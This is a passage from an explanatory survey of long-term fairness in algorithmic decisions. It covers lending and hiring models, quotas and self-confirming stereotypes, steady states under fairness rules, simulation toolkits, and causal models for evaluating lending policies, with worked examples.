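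When the aim was to equalise the groups, the lender's later loss was lowest with no weight on fairness. As the weight approached 0.4, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. Because there were so many more white applicants, the profit lost on them exceeded the gain on Black applicants.

The 50-point penalty for rejection makes lending look better for borrowers. With a 75-point gain for repayment, a loan leaves someone with a higher expected score than a rejection if their chance of repaying is above 44%. Without the penalty, the threshold is 67%, as in the earlier worked example. The lender's gain at the break-even point doesn't depend on the penalty.

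### Accuracy that improves because people do worse

So far, the bank's loss has meant lost money, and rejecting an applicant has cost it nothing. But researchers often measure a model's performance by its accuracy, which also counts rejecting someone who would have repaid as an error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that doing harm can raise a model's accuracy.

Suppose both kinds of error count equally and an applicant has a 0.5 chance of repaying. If the lender rejects them and their chance of repaying stays the same, it has a 0.5 chance of being wrong about them next time as well. Now suppose the lender accepts them, and that repaying would leave their future chance of repaying unchanged while a default would lower it to 0.2. Half the time they repay, and the lender's later chance of being wrong is still 0.5. The other half they default, and the lender can then reject them with only a 0.2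 chance of being wrong. The expected later error falls from 0.5 to 0.35 solely because borrowers who default become less creditworthy.

The same thing happened in a simulated population whose scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the fairness weight grew, Black applicants became less qualified on average. The accuracy-based loss improved, so small weights again appeared worse than larger ones on both fairness and accuracy, but the money-based loss never improved.

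Equal opportunity has a similar weakness, because among rejected people it counts only those who would have succeeded. If rejection damages people's prospects more than a default does, a stricter policy can turn qualified people into unqualified ones, who then drop out of the count. When either measure improves, a lender should also check whether its applicants have become more or less likely to repay.

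### What one return visit can't settle

Valdrighi and colleagues compare policies only by their second-round loss. The bank also loses money in the first round on the people it accepts below break-even, and counting that loss can only narrow the range of dominated weights. It wouldn't eliminate the range, because the bank loses almost nothing on those first loans when it lowers the cut-off only slightly.

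The analysis also stops before the bank retrains its model or people apply a third time, and the researchers leave repeated rounds and stable policies to future work. So the result doesn't show that the same weight would remain best, or where the groups would end up. The best policy they found may not be performatively optimal either, because they compared only policies from the old curve.

The model also assumes that a given score always implies the same chance of repaying, so someone who gains 75 points becomes a correspondingly safer borrower. A real loan might raise a borrower's score much more than their chance of repaying, and the bank's later profit would then shrink or disappear.

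The fairness weight helps partly because it offsets short-sightedness. The policy without it maximises this round's profit and ignores the next. A bank that planned one round ahead would lower its cut-off for both groups even if it had no concern for fairness. Similarly, *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) reports that in simulated lending under equality of opportunity, a learning system that took people's responses into account earned six to seven times the profit of one that didn't, and it left a smaller wealth gap. Competition might explain why a real bank doesn't plan this way, since a borrower who repays one bank can take the next loan from another.

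### The price over many rounds

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, studied longer periods. They call a policy fair if the groups' average scores end up within α points of each other, and define the price of fairness as

1 − (profit of the best fair policy) / (profit of the best policy),

in the worst case over all possible populations.

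For a single round, this price is at least 1 minus a multiple of α, the permitted gap, so a fair lender can lose almost all its profit as α shrinks to zero. The proof uses two groups of equal size. Everyone in A is sure to repay, while everyone in B has a slightly lower score at which the lender only breaks even. All the profit comes from A, but lending to A raises its average score, while lending to B hardly raises B's. To keep the averages close, the lender must refuse nearly everyone in A. The price can be just as high when the two groups are almost identical, if most people in both are too risky for the lender to accept.

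Over many rounds, the price of fairness can fall almost to zero if the lender follows an investment policy, accepting people whose scores should rise even if it expects to lose money on them at first. Scores have a maximum, so people in both groups who keep improving eventually reach it, and the early losses become small next to the later profits. In one version of the model, the price falls to a small multiple of the chance that an accepted person fails. In another, where the lender observes many attempts before updating a score, the price is zero.

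These results need strong assumptions. The version in which fairness still causes the decision-maker a small loss requires everyone worth accepting to be almost certain to succeed, and each success must cut the chance of failure by at least two thirds. Some people in the worked example have a 0.7 chance of repaying, which is far too low. The version with no loss assumes that acceptance raises everyone's expected score, which rules out the borrowers whom demographic parity harmed. Both versions also allow a gap large enough to cover the scores of people the lender never accepts.

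The simulation is more encouraging because the policy still worked when one of the assumptions didn't hold. Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people for 100 rounds. The investment policy produced a smaller gap and more total profit than a policy that maximised immediate profit and two that enforced fairness in each round. The investment policy had no fairness rule, so this result is again mainly evidence for long-term planning.

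### Criteria that conflict only while people stay the same

Fairness can also involve a different tradeoff, because satisfying one criterion usually means violating another. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each group, which satisfies equalized odds. If 70% of group B is qualified but only 50% of group A, then 90% of the people it accepts from B are qualified, compared with 80% of those from A. This violates sufficiency, which requires people who receive the same decision to succeed at the same rate in both groups. The employer also accepts 62% of B but only 50% of A, which violates demographic parity. Alexandra Chouldechova and a group led by Jon Kleinberg proved that no policy can generally satisfy any two of these three criteria. The exceptions are perfect prediction and groups with equal rates of qualification.

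In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) treat the second exception as something an employer can bring about. Workers invest in skills in response to hiring policy, so a suitable policy could bring both groups to the same level of qualification. If both reached 70% in the example, all three criteria would hold at once.

This fails if the employer can set only one cut-off for each group. When training costs more for people in A, using the same cut-off for everyone leaves A less skilled. A different cut-off for A could encourage people in it to train more, but the error rates would then differ between the groups. An employer that assesses many skills can use the weights on skills that workers can improve to influence how much they train, and the weights on fixed traits to even out the error rates.

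Somerstep and colleagues proved that such policies exist when there are enough skills and the groups differ either in their starting skills or in their training costs. The employer must know how workers will respond, which is a demanding requirement. It may also have to weight the same interview results differently for each group, even though the error rates come out equal. The theory describes the workforce only after it has fully adjusted, so it doesn't cover what happens to people hired or rejected before then.

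Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, doubt that groups' underlying disadvantages will fade, and change the stakes of the decision instead. Suppose that meeting a requirement costs everyone in group A one unit more than their counterparts in B, and raises anyone's chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points. The two groups then comply at the same rate only if acceptance is worth two units more to people in A. With that difference in stakes, the decision can satisfy both equalized odds and equal success rates among those accepted, but it rewards A more than B for acceptance. They prove that this inequality is unavoidable whenever one group's costs are higher across the board. If the two groups' cost distributions cross, equal stakes can be enough, though in some cases only by discouraging people from complying.

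## Where do groups end up after many rounds of decisions?

In some of the models so far, the two groups end up equally qualified, while in others the gap between them never closes, as can happen in Williams and Kolter's model when the bank has no fairness rule. Both outcomes are steady states, conditions of the population that stay the same from one round to the next under a given policy. The steady state a group reaches depends on how its members respond to decisions, and sometimes on where the group started.

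### Beliefs that make themselves true

Economists worked on this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993) models employers choosing workers for a demanding, better-paid job. An employer sees a worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker is qualified. Workers become qualified by training beforehand. Training costs some people more than others, but the distribution of costs is the same in both groups.

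One version of the model uses a test with three results. Anyone who passes is certainly qualified, anyone who fails certainly isn't, and the rest get an unclear result. The numbers here are invented:

- A qualified worker has a 50% chance of an unclear result and otherwise passes. An unqualified worker has a 10% chance of an unclear result and otherwise fails.
- The job is worth 0.8 to any worker, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
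- An employer gains 1 from giving the job to a qualified worker and loses 5 from giving it to an unqualified one.

The employer therefore accepts someone only if the chance that they are qualified is at least 5/6, or 83%. If the employer believes that 72% of a group has trained, a member with an unclear result is qualified with probability

0.72 × 0.5 / (0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.1) = 93%,

and gets the job. If the employer believes that only 40% has trained, the same calculation gives 77%, and the worker doesn't get it. The employer's decision changes when the believed share is 50%.

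Whether workers train depends on how employers treat unclear results. If employers accept them, a trained worker is sure to get the job and an untrained one has a 10% chance. Training raises the chance of getting the job by 90 percentage points, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the 72% of workers whose costs are below 0.72 train. If employers reject unclear results, a trained worker has a 50% chance and an untrained one has none. Training is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so 40% of workers train.

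Employers can thus correctly believe that 72% of group B and 40% of group A are qualified, although the groups started out identical. Everyone would gain if A moved to the higher level, including the employers, who would have more qualified people to choose from. But no single employer can cause this, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. Requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would work if a regulator could see everything that employers see. Coate and Loury think this is unlikely, so they study a quota instead.

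### Two outcomes of the same quota

The quota requires equal acceptance rates (demographic parity). In the example, employers accept 74.8% of group B. Accepting everyone in A with a pass or an unclear result gives a rate of only 46%. Employers could close the gap by rejecting people in B, but if A is less than about a tenth of the workforce, it costs them less to hire people in A who failed. Of every 100 people in A, 54 failed and employers need to hire 28.8 of them, or 53%.

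This makes training less valuable to people in A. An untrained person in A now has a 58% chance of the job, so training raises that chance by only 42 percentage points, which is worth 0.34. The share of A that trains drops from 40% to 34%. In the next round employers must hire even more people who failed, which discourages training further, and the share settles at 28%. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. Group A gets the job as often as group B does, but employers correctly think less of its skills than they did before the quota. The gain in jobs lasts only as long as the quota, because employers go back to rejecting unclear results from A if the government lifts it.

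A state in which 72% of both groups train would also be steady, but it is unstable under the quota. If A's share falls slightly below 72%, the same process lowers it to 28%.

The quota can also succeed, for example when the job is worth 0.5 to workers and employers gain 1.5 from a qualified worker. Employers then accept unclear results from any group they believe is at least 40% qualified. Without a quota, employers' beliefs can be self-confirming when 45% of B and 25% of A train. Under a quota, with A making up less than 4% of the workforce, employers start by hiring only 27% of the people in A who failed. Training then raises an A worker's chance of being hired by 66 percentage points, compared with 50 before the quota, and 33% of A train. After four rounds, the share of A that trains passes 40%. Employers would then accept unclear results from A without the quota, so the government can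 remove it.

The outcome depends on whether the quota adds more to a trained worker's chance of the job than to an untrained one's. Coate and Loury give a rough rule for when a quota is sure to remove the belief that one group is less qualified. Either the test must reveal little about who has trained, or training must be a poor investment for the average worker even when employers reward it as much as they ever would. The average worker in the example has a training cost of 0.5. Training can be worth at most 0.72 in the example's first case and 0.45 in its second, so it is a poor investment for that worker only in the second. Either condition guarantees only that employers end up with the same belief about both groups, which could happen because they come to think less of B.

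The argument also applies when the groups actually differ. If worse schools make training harder for group A, even a mild quota can widen the gap in skills while it narrows the gap in jobs. Coate and Loury therefore consider it more reliable to reward workers directly for advancing than to make employers promote them.

A quota may do better if it applies only at the start of a career. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu, 2017) models a labour market with temporary and permanent jobs. Firms must hire equal shares of each group into temporary jobs, but they fill permanent jobs with whoever performed best. Workers hired under the quota still have to earn a good reputation to advance, so they still have a reason to invest in skills. Their good reputations also raise the reputation of their group, which encourages its later members to invest. Under certain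 market conditions, the quota can eventually end without the gap returning, and the result is better for some people and worse for nobody than when firms ignore group membership or use it to guess at skill. The model doesn't show whether temporary affirmative action has had lasting effects in practice.

### The four transition probabilities

In Coate and Loury's model, workers calculate what training is worth. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) leaves out this calculation and models only its result, using four probabilities for each group. T₁₁ is the chance that a qualified person who is accepted will be qualified next round, and T₁₀ is the chance for a qualified person who is rejected. T₀₁ and T₀₀ are the corresponding chances for unqualified people who are accepted and rejected. Each probability includes the effects of everything that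 might influence the person's response, such as willingness to make an effort, the burden of making it and the level of community support.

Let q be the qualified share of a group, a the chance that the policy accepts a qualified person, and b the chance that it accepts an unqualified one. In the next round the qualified share is

q′ = q g₁ + (1 − q) g₀,

where

g₁ = a T₁₁ + (1 − a) T₁₀ and g₀ = b T₀₁ + (1 − b) T₀₀.

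Here g₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified, and g₀ the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. In a steady state, as many people lose their qualification as gain one, so q(1 − g₁) = (1 − q)g₀. Solving for q gives

q = g₀ / (g₀ + 1 − g₁).

As an example, let qualified people stay qualified with chance 0.9 if accepted and 0.6 if rejected, and let unqualified people become qualified with chance 0.3 if accepted and 0.1 if rejected. A lenient employer accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified. Then

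g₁ = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84,

g₀ = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14,

and the qualified share settles at 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.16) = 47%. A strict employer accepts 50% and 5%. Now g₁ is 0.75 and g₀ is 0.11, and the share settles at 0.11 / 0.36 = 31%.

The strict employer makes fewer mistaken hires per round but ends up with a less qualified group to hire from. Under either policy, the share of the group that is qualified at the start doesn't affect the final share. With the lenient employer, a group that starts at 80% qualified goes to 70%, 63% and 58%, while a group that starts at 10% goes to 21%, 29% and 34%, and both eventually settle at 47%.

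### When rejection spurs effort

The example assumes that acceptance helps. An accepted person may get training, contacts or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. They also describe an opposing "lack of motivation" effect, in which accepted people may stop trying while rejected people work harder. The two effects can act together, and the stronger one may differ between qualified and unqualified people, which gives four cases.

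To compare them, keep the same numbers and swap the chances for accepted and rejected people where rejection is the better spur.

| Who does better after acceptance? | Lenient employer | Strict employer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 47% | 31% |
| Nobody | 43% | 54% |
| Only unqualified people | 29% | 31% |
| Only qualified people | 62% | 54% |

When rejection motivates everyone to improve, the strict employer ends up with the more qualified group. In the third row, the two policies are so close that a small change in any of the numbers could reverse their order. Zhang and colleagues warn of this sensitivity in both mixed cases, and their main theorems cover only the pure cases.

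That limits how far the theorems apply to loans. The one-step lending model belongs in the last row of the table, because a loan helps people who repay and hurts people who default. Lending could belong in the first row instead if the lender gave unqualified borrowers enough advice and support for a loan to make them more creditworthy on average, even counting the defaults.

### One steady state, several or none

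So far each employer's policy has stayed fixed. In the full model, the decision-maker sees only a score, and in every round it chooses the cut-offs that maximise its immediate profit, with or without a fairness rule. When a larger share of a group is qualified, a member with a given score is more likely to be qualified, so the profit-maximising cut-off for that group is lower. Decisions therefore both affect the qualified share and depend on it.

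A hypothetical employer is lenient towards any group that is at least 40% qualified and strict towards any other. If acceptance helps everyone, a group that starts above 40% settles at 47%, and one that starts below settles at 31%. The gap never closes, even though both groups respond to decisions in the same way and the employer uses the same rule for both. Coate and Loury's two self-confirming beliefs have the same structure.

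If rejection instead motivates everyone to improve, both groups reach 43%, wherever they began. A group below the threshold faces the strict policy and improves until it crosses. But if the employer becomes lenient only when the share reaches 50%, the share falls below 50% under the lenient policy and rises back above it under the strict one, so the group alternates between about 46% and 50% indefinitely.

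Zhang and colleagues proved that at least one steady state exists if the cut-offs change continuously with the groups' qualified shares and none of the four probabilities is exactly 0 or 1. (The invented employer's policy jumps, which is why it can fail to have one.) Their condition for a single steady state uses the ratio

h = (1 − g₁) / g₀,

which is the chance of losing one's qualification divided by the chance of gaining one. The steady-state share is 1/(1 + h). There is only one steady state if a group's h changes by less than one unit for each unit change in the other group's qualified share. When acceptance helps everyone, the same must be true for changes in the group's own share, because that is where success can feed on itself. Both conditions hold if acceptance and rejection have similar enough effects on people.

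A population with a single steady state may never reach it. Zhang and colleagues simulated detention decisions using court records on reoffending, with 125 sets of transition probabilities. Where detention made people less likely to reoffend, the rates never settled in 29% of the sets. More reoffending led to more detention, which reduced reoffending, which led to less detention.

### When fairness rules close the gap

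To compare fairness rules, Zhang and colleagues assume a single steady state and separate two reasons why groups might differ.

In one case, the groups respond differently to decisions, but equally qualified people get the same scores whatever their group. In college admissions, for example, richer applicants may be able to afford more tutoring after a rejection. A college that ignores fairness sets a higher cut-off for the less qualified group, because a given score is weaker evidence of qualification there. Equal opportunity makes the cut-offs the same, and demographic parity makes the less qualified group's cut-off the lower one. Either rule leads to more acceptances in that group and fewer in the other. This narrows the gap in qualification if acceptance helps everyone, and widens it if rejection spurs everyone to improve. The less qualified group never overtakes the other in either case.

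The groups may instead respond in the same way but get different scores. Zhang and colleagues consider a case where qualified people score alike in both groups, but unqualified people score lower in A than in B, so the test detects unqualified people better in A. Where acceptance helps people improve, fewer unqualified people in A improve, because fewer are accepted by mistake. If the gain from accepting a qualified person is large enough relative to the loss from accepting an unqualified one, maximising profit alone leaves A less qualified than B. Equal opportunity always narrows this gap without reversing it, while demographic parity may narrow it or push A ahead of B.

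Fairness rules can also create a gap. If profit maximisation alone would bring two groups to the same level, but their scores are distributed differently, both rules lead them to different levels. Such equality occurs only with rather special parameter values, so the result is mostly a warning against adopting a rule without first checking where the groups are heading.

Even a decision-maker that is free to use any cut-offs may be unable to equalise the groups. In the running example, a group settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20% qualified if everyone is rejected, and at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% if everyone is accepted. No policy can make it settle outside that range. Suppose a second group has worse chances. Its qualified members stay qualified with chance 0.7 if accepted and 0.5 if rejected, and its unqualified members become qualified with chance 0.1 if accepted and 0.05 if rejected. Its range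 is 9% to 25%. The employer could then equalise the two groups only at a level between 20% and 25%, by accepting nearly everyone in the second group and almost nobody in the first. If the second group's chances were a little worse still, the ranges wouldn't overlap.

In that situation it makes more sense to change the probabilities themselves, for example by training accepted people or supporting rejected ones. Raising any of the four always raises the group's steady-state share. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) objects that this shows each group gains, but not that the gap between them shrinks. It also objects that most models of this kind treat the background conditions as fixed and vary only who gets approved.

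Zhang and colleagues also ran their model on the 2003 credit scores, assuming that loans help everyone. Demographic parity generally produced a smaller gap between Black and white repayment rates than equal opportunity did, and when both groups responded alike, it usually came close to eliminating the gap. When rejected borrowers were unlikely to stay creditworthy, the gap under equal opportunity grew as loans became more helpful to unqualified borrowers. It was wider if Black borrowers also had lower transition probabilities. Demographic parity does far better here than in the one-step model, where the same rule on the same scores could lower the Black group's average. The difference comes from the assumed effect of a loan on someone who can't repay it, which can't be read from the data.

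### Simulating what the equations can't solve

In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google simulated how a population changes step by step, rather than proving where it ends up. In their toolkit, *ML-fairness-gym*, a program that plays the role of a decision-maker, such as a bank, acts on a simulated population, observes some of the results and acts again. They used the toolkit to extend three existing models, on lending, admissions and the allocation of attention.

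The lending simulation repeats the one-step credit model over many rounds. One bank maximises profit, and another maximises profit under an equal-opportunity constraint. The constrained bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group and lent to more people who then defaulted, so the gap in credit scores ended up wider than with the other bank. The disadvantaged group also received many more loans. Google does not conclude which bank served the group better, because that depends on whether credit scores or access to credit is the better measure of welfare.

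The simulation also exposed a problem with the criterion itself. The bank met equal opportunity at every step, but not over the whole period. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. A small example makes the arithmetic plain:

| | Group A: would repay | A: accepted | Group B: would repay | B: accepted |
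|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 50 | 45 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Both years | 150 | 95 (63%) | 150 | 115 (77%) |

The bank treats the groups alike each year, but more of group A's good applicants came in the year when credit was tight. An auditor could pass or fail this bank depending on which period they examine.

In the attention simulation, an inspector looks for incidents at several sites but can't cover them all. The simulation generalises the patrol model of Ensign and colleagues, and incident rates can respond to the inspector's presence. Whether a simple rule is fair can depend on that response. Suppose one site has 10 incidents a day and another has 6. If the rates are fixed, an inspector who always goes to the worse site will never visit the second. But if each visit cuts a site's daily incidents by one and each day of neglect adds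 one, the two sites are level after two days, and the inspector then alternates between them. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, say the main lesson of these simulations is that hand-written rules that worked in static settings are hard to carry over to dynamic ones.

The admissions simulation builds on models of strategic manipulation, where applicants can pay to raise their scores without becoming better students. Suppose a place is worth 10 to every applicant, and each extra point costs 1 for people in B and 2 for people in A. With a cut-off of 70, people in B can get in with a true score of 60, and people in A with 65. If the college learns this and wants students with a true score of at least 70, it might raise the cut-off to 80. People in B would then need a true score of 70, as the college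 intended, but an applicant from A with a true score of 70 could only reach 75 and would be rejected.

In all three settings, D'Amour and colleagues found that analyzing a single step gave an incomplete picture. They don't present the simulations as forecasts. ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* advises against taking the lending or admissions label too seriously, and recommends looking for the same patterns in real data and field tests. Researchers still use the lending simulator as a test bed. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) adds a drift term to it, so that people's qualifications can also change for reasons unrelated to the bank.

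### Gaps that survive equal treatment

An employer who applies one rule to everybody and ignores group membership may still end up with a lasting gap between groups, as Reilly Raab and Yang Liu (2021) showed in *Unintended Selection*. In their model, people copy whoever is doing well within their own group, and the decision-maker keeps retraining one model on the whole population. Eventually qualified and unqualified people do equally well, once the cost of being qualified is counted, so nobody has a reason to switch. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified at that point, the gap stays, even though the groups differed only in where they started.

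Using a separate rule for each group sometimes helps. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, studied people who invest in skills according to what their group can expect to gain. When some rule can perfectly distinguish qualified from unqualified people, separate rules lead to the best outcome for every group. When no such rule exists, separate rules may help or harm a group, depending on where it began. Even then, subsidising the cost of investment gave the disadvantaged group better steady states.

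This supports Coate and Loury's preference for paying workers over constraining employers, but the effect of a subsidy depends on how it is designed. Yu and colleagues cite two earlier models in which a subsidy for the disadvantaged group, chosen to improve the institution's own results, widened the gap.

People's expectations can also produce a gap. In *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025), candidates choose their effort based on the bias they perceive. When only one in ten candidates could succeed, the resulting difference in effort cut the disadvantaged group's representation ratio (where 1 means parity) to 0.2 or less, except when the perceived disparity was mild.

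Even in a steady state with no gap, groups may be equal only on average over time. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models access to college with an element of chance. When neither group has an advantage, the groups are equal on average in the long run, but chance repeatedly creates temporary gaps between them. If the group with more high-achieving members gets even a very small advantage from its social network, the gap becomes permanent. A college that stopped checking once acceptance rates were equal could therefore miss a later gap, and it couldn't tell from a single measurement whether that gap would close by itself.

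## What does a causal model of the process add?

The models so far differ mostly in their assumptions about what a decision does to people, such as whether a loan helps someone who can't repay it. A structural causal model sets out these assumptions in separate equations, so a lender can check some against its records and vary the rest.

### Observing a decision and imposing one

A structural causal model contains named variables, such as an applicant's score, and hidden causes, which stand for everything else that affects them. Each named variable has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect.

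For the invented lender in the first example, repayment could depend on the score and a hidden number U, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An applicant would repay if U is below the chance of repaying at their score, which was 40% at 500 and 60% at 600. Someone with U = 0.5 would therefore default at a score of 500 and repay at 600. Only the hidden causes are random, and the equations determine everything else.

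That lender accepted 50 of the 100 people in group A, and 36 of those 50, or 72%, would repay. If it had accepted everyone in A, only 56% would have repaid. The 72% is the repayment rate among people observed to get a loan. To find the rate when everyone is given a loan, we delete the model's equation for the decision D, along with every arrow into D, and set D = 1. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this framework, writes this as do(D = 1). The two rates differ because the score influences both the decision and repayment.

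Researchers can also use the equations to work out what would have happened to one person under different conditions, which they call a counterfactual. Zemel (2019), in *Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, a university lecture, gives the steps: infer the hidden causes from what did happen, change an equation, and recalculate. If a borrower with a score of 500 defaulted, U must be above 0.4. With a score of 600, the same borrower would have repaid if U was between 0.4 and 0.6, which has a probability of 0.2/0.6, or one third.

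Few lenders want to accept everyone, so a more useful change is to replace the decision equation with a different rule, such as a lower cut-off for group A. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) calls this a policy intervention. It assumes that every other equation stays the same. If applicants would drill for a test only under the new policy, the model needs an arrow from the policy to their scores.

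### A minimal model of repeated decisions

Creager and colleagues start with the smallest model that can represent unfairness over time. With G for a person's group, Xₖ for their features in round k and Dₖ for the decision, it is

G = f_G(U),

X₀ = f₀(G, U₀),

Dₖ = f_D(Xₖ, G, Vₖ),

Xₖ₊₁ = f_X(Xₖ, Dₖ, G, Wₖ),

where U, U₀, Vₖ and Wₖ are hidden causes. Group membership never changes, and it affects the first features, every decision and every transition to new features. A gap can therefore arise because one group starts lower, because the policy treats it differently, or because its members gain less from the same decision.

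A policy that ignores group membership removes G only from the third equation. Group membership still affects the initial features and every transition, so the gap can keep growing.

### The lending model as a diagram

Creager and colleagues redrew several existing models in this form, including Hu's labour market model and a model of people who leave a service that makes too many errors about them. The arrows in the one-step lending model and the assumptions behind them are as follows.

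| Variable | Direct causes | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Group | Group membership can be a cause |
| Decision | Score, group | The bank uses nothing else that predicts repayment |
| Would repay | Score, group | Getting the loan doesn't change whether the person is someone who would repay it |
| Bank's profit | Decision, would repay | Refusing a good borrower costs the bank nothing |
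| Next score | Score, decision, would repay | A refusal leaves the score unchanged, and both groups gain or lose the same number of points |

Each applicant also has a separate copy of the diagram, with no arrows between copies, so in the model, refusing one person a loan can't affect whether a relative repays.

When Creager and colleagues wrote out the equations, they found that the theory of Liu and colleagues didn't match the code behind the credit-score results. In the theory, two people with the same score have the same chance of repaying, whatever their group, but the code lets that chance differ between groups. Creager and colleagues drew the diagram to match the code. They also noticed that a similar-looking lending model from 2019 has no arrow from a decision to the same person's future, because decisions in that model change only the next population.

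### Evaluating a policy nobody has tried

Liu and colleagues assumed that the bank knows every equation in the model. A real bank has only its records, and it may not want to experiment on applicants to find out whether a new policy harms them. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under an old policy to estimate the effects of a new one.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, half with a 0.9 chance of repaying and half with a 0.7 chance. As in the earlier worked example, the bank expects to earn 0.5 on each loan to the first half and lose 0.5 on each loan to the second. Its old policy accepted 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, so it made 450 loans to the first half and 50 to the second, with an average profit of 0.4 per loan. A manager who applied that average to a new policy of accepting everyone would predict a profit of 400, but the true expected profit is zero.

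In the diagram, score and group are the only common causes of the decision and the profit, so they satisfy the backdoor criterion. This means that among people who match on both, those who got loans are typical of those who didn't. The bank can therefore correct the total by dividing each recorded profit by the chance that the old policy would make that loan. The good loans then count for 450 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 250 and the bad ones for 50 × (−0.5) / 0.1 = −250, which gives the correct total of zero.

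This method is unstable when some of the chances are very small, because a few loans then count for a great deal. Creager and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator, which combines the weighting with a prediction. It estimates the profit per applicant as the average of

mᵢ + Cᵢ (uᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ.

Here mᵢ is the predicted profit from treating applicant i as the new policy would, and uᵢ is the recorded profit. Cᵢ is 1 if the old decision agrees with the new policy and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is the chance that they agree, given the score and group.

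Suppose the bank wrongly predicts a profit of 0.2 on each of the 500 weaker applicants, or +100 in total. It actually earned 0.7 less than predicted on each of the 50 who got loans. Dividing that shortfall by their 0.1 chance of getting a loan gives a correction of 50 × (−0.7) / 0.1 = −350, so the corrected total is again −250. If the predictions were right but the chances were wrong, the prediction errors would average out to zero and the estimate would still be right. The estimate can be off only if both are wrong.

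To test this, Creager and colleagues simulated 13 sets of 10,000 applicants from the lending model, with the usual score changes of +75 and −150 and a loss of 4 on each default. The old policy used a cut-off of 620 for both groups. A strict cut-off would leave no records of loans to people below it, so they reversed each decision with a probability of 0.1. They then estimated the profit of other policies, with cut-offs from 300 to 845 in steps of five.

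The doubly robust estimator had a smaller error than a plain regression in both groups, across the range of cut-offs. The regression was least accurate at low cut-offs, because the old policy had made few loans to people with low scores. Estimates of the groups' score changes followed the same pattern.

Creager and colleagues next used each estimator to choose a policy. For each of ten values of λ from 0 to 0.9, they searched all 12,100 pairs of cut-offs for the pair that maximised profit minus λ times the gap in equal opportunity. The gap is hard to estimate because it depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid. A lottery would give loans without regard to who would repay, so its borrowers would repay at the same rate as the whole population. They therefore estimated the repayment rates of ten imaginary lotteries and averaged them. When they checked the chosen policies against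 the simulator's true outcomes, those chosen with the doubly robust estimator scored higher.

The comparison makes the diagram look somewhat more useful than it is. A regression on score and group relies on the same diagram and would also have been right if its formula had matched the true repayment curve, so the experiment mostly shows the value of a better estimator. It is also weak evidence about what happens when the diagram is wrong, because the data came from the model that the diagram describes. Few banks reverse a tenth of their decisions at random, though a bank that wants to evaluate lower cut-offs may have to approve some applicants below the current one at random.

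### Changing other parts of the system

If a lender knows the equations, or is willing to assume them, it can simulate changes to more than its own policy. Creager and colleagues added a credit bureau that turns a person's features into the score the bank sees. They had the bureau report 600 for anyone whose true score was lower. The protected group's average outcome got worse whenever the bank's cut-off for that group was below 600, because the inflated scores led the bank to lend to many people who were unlikely to repay. The bank's profit was more sensitive to the change under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. Creager and colleagues think a real bureau is unlikely to do this, since it makes its money from accurate scores.

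They also ran the model for several rounds to see what happens when a bank that enforces equal opportunity gets the repayment chances wrong. In one version, the bank set its cut-offs using a single repayment curve for both groups, although the true curves differed. In the other, people actually repaid according to the single curve. Profit barely changed in either version, so a bank that tracked only its profit could easily miss the error. The groups' score changes were more sensitive to it, especially in the second version.

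### Fairness along chosen paths

Changing someone's group in the model could affect a later decision through many paths. *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) defines fairness by limiting path-specific effects, which include only the influence transmitted along chosen paths in the causal graph.

Their long-term measure compares two simulated populations. One starts with group B's features and the other with group A's, but in every round the policy treats everyone as a member of A. Any difference in their acceptance rates in the final round therefore comes from the starting features and how earlier decisions changed them. The short-term measure holds the features fixed and changes only the group that the policy sees. The designer can leave out causal paths through features that are legitimate grounds for a decision and that the decisions don't influence,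 but must judge which grounds are legitimate.

Hu and Zhang train a policy to keep both measures and its prediction errors small. As in performative prediction, they repeatedly retrain the policy on the population it would produce, until the policy stops changing. They compared it with three conventional models on 5,000 simulated loan applicants over five rounds.

| Model | Long-term gap, round 1 | Long-term gap, round 5 | Short-term gap, round 5 | Accuracy, round 5 |
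|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0.058 | 0.340 | 0.174 | 91.7% |
| Demographic parity | 0.180 | 0.481 | 0.232 | 72.5% |
| Equal opportunity | 0.080 | 0.352 | 0.020 | 81.4% |
| Hu and Zhang's policy | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 69.2% |

A four-round simulation starting from 3,000 real Taiwanese credit-card records gave a similar result. The long-term gap ended at 0.003 and accuracy was 69%, compared with 0.433 and 82% without a fairness rule.

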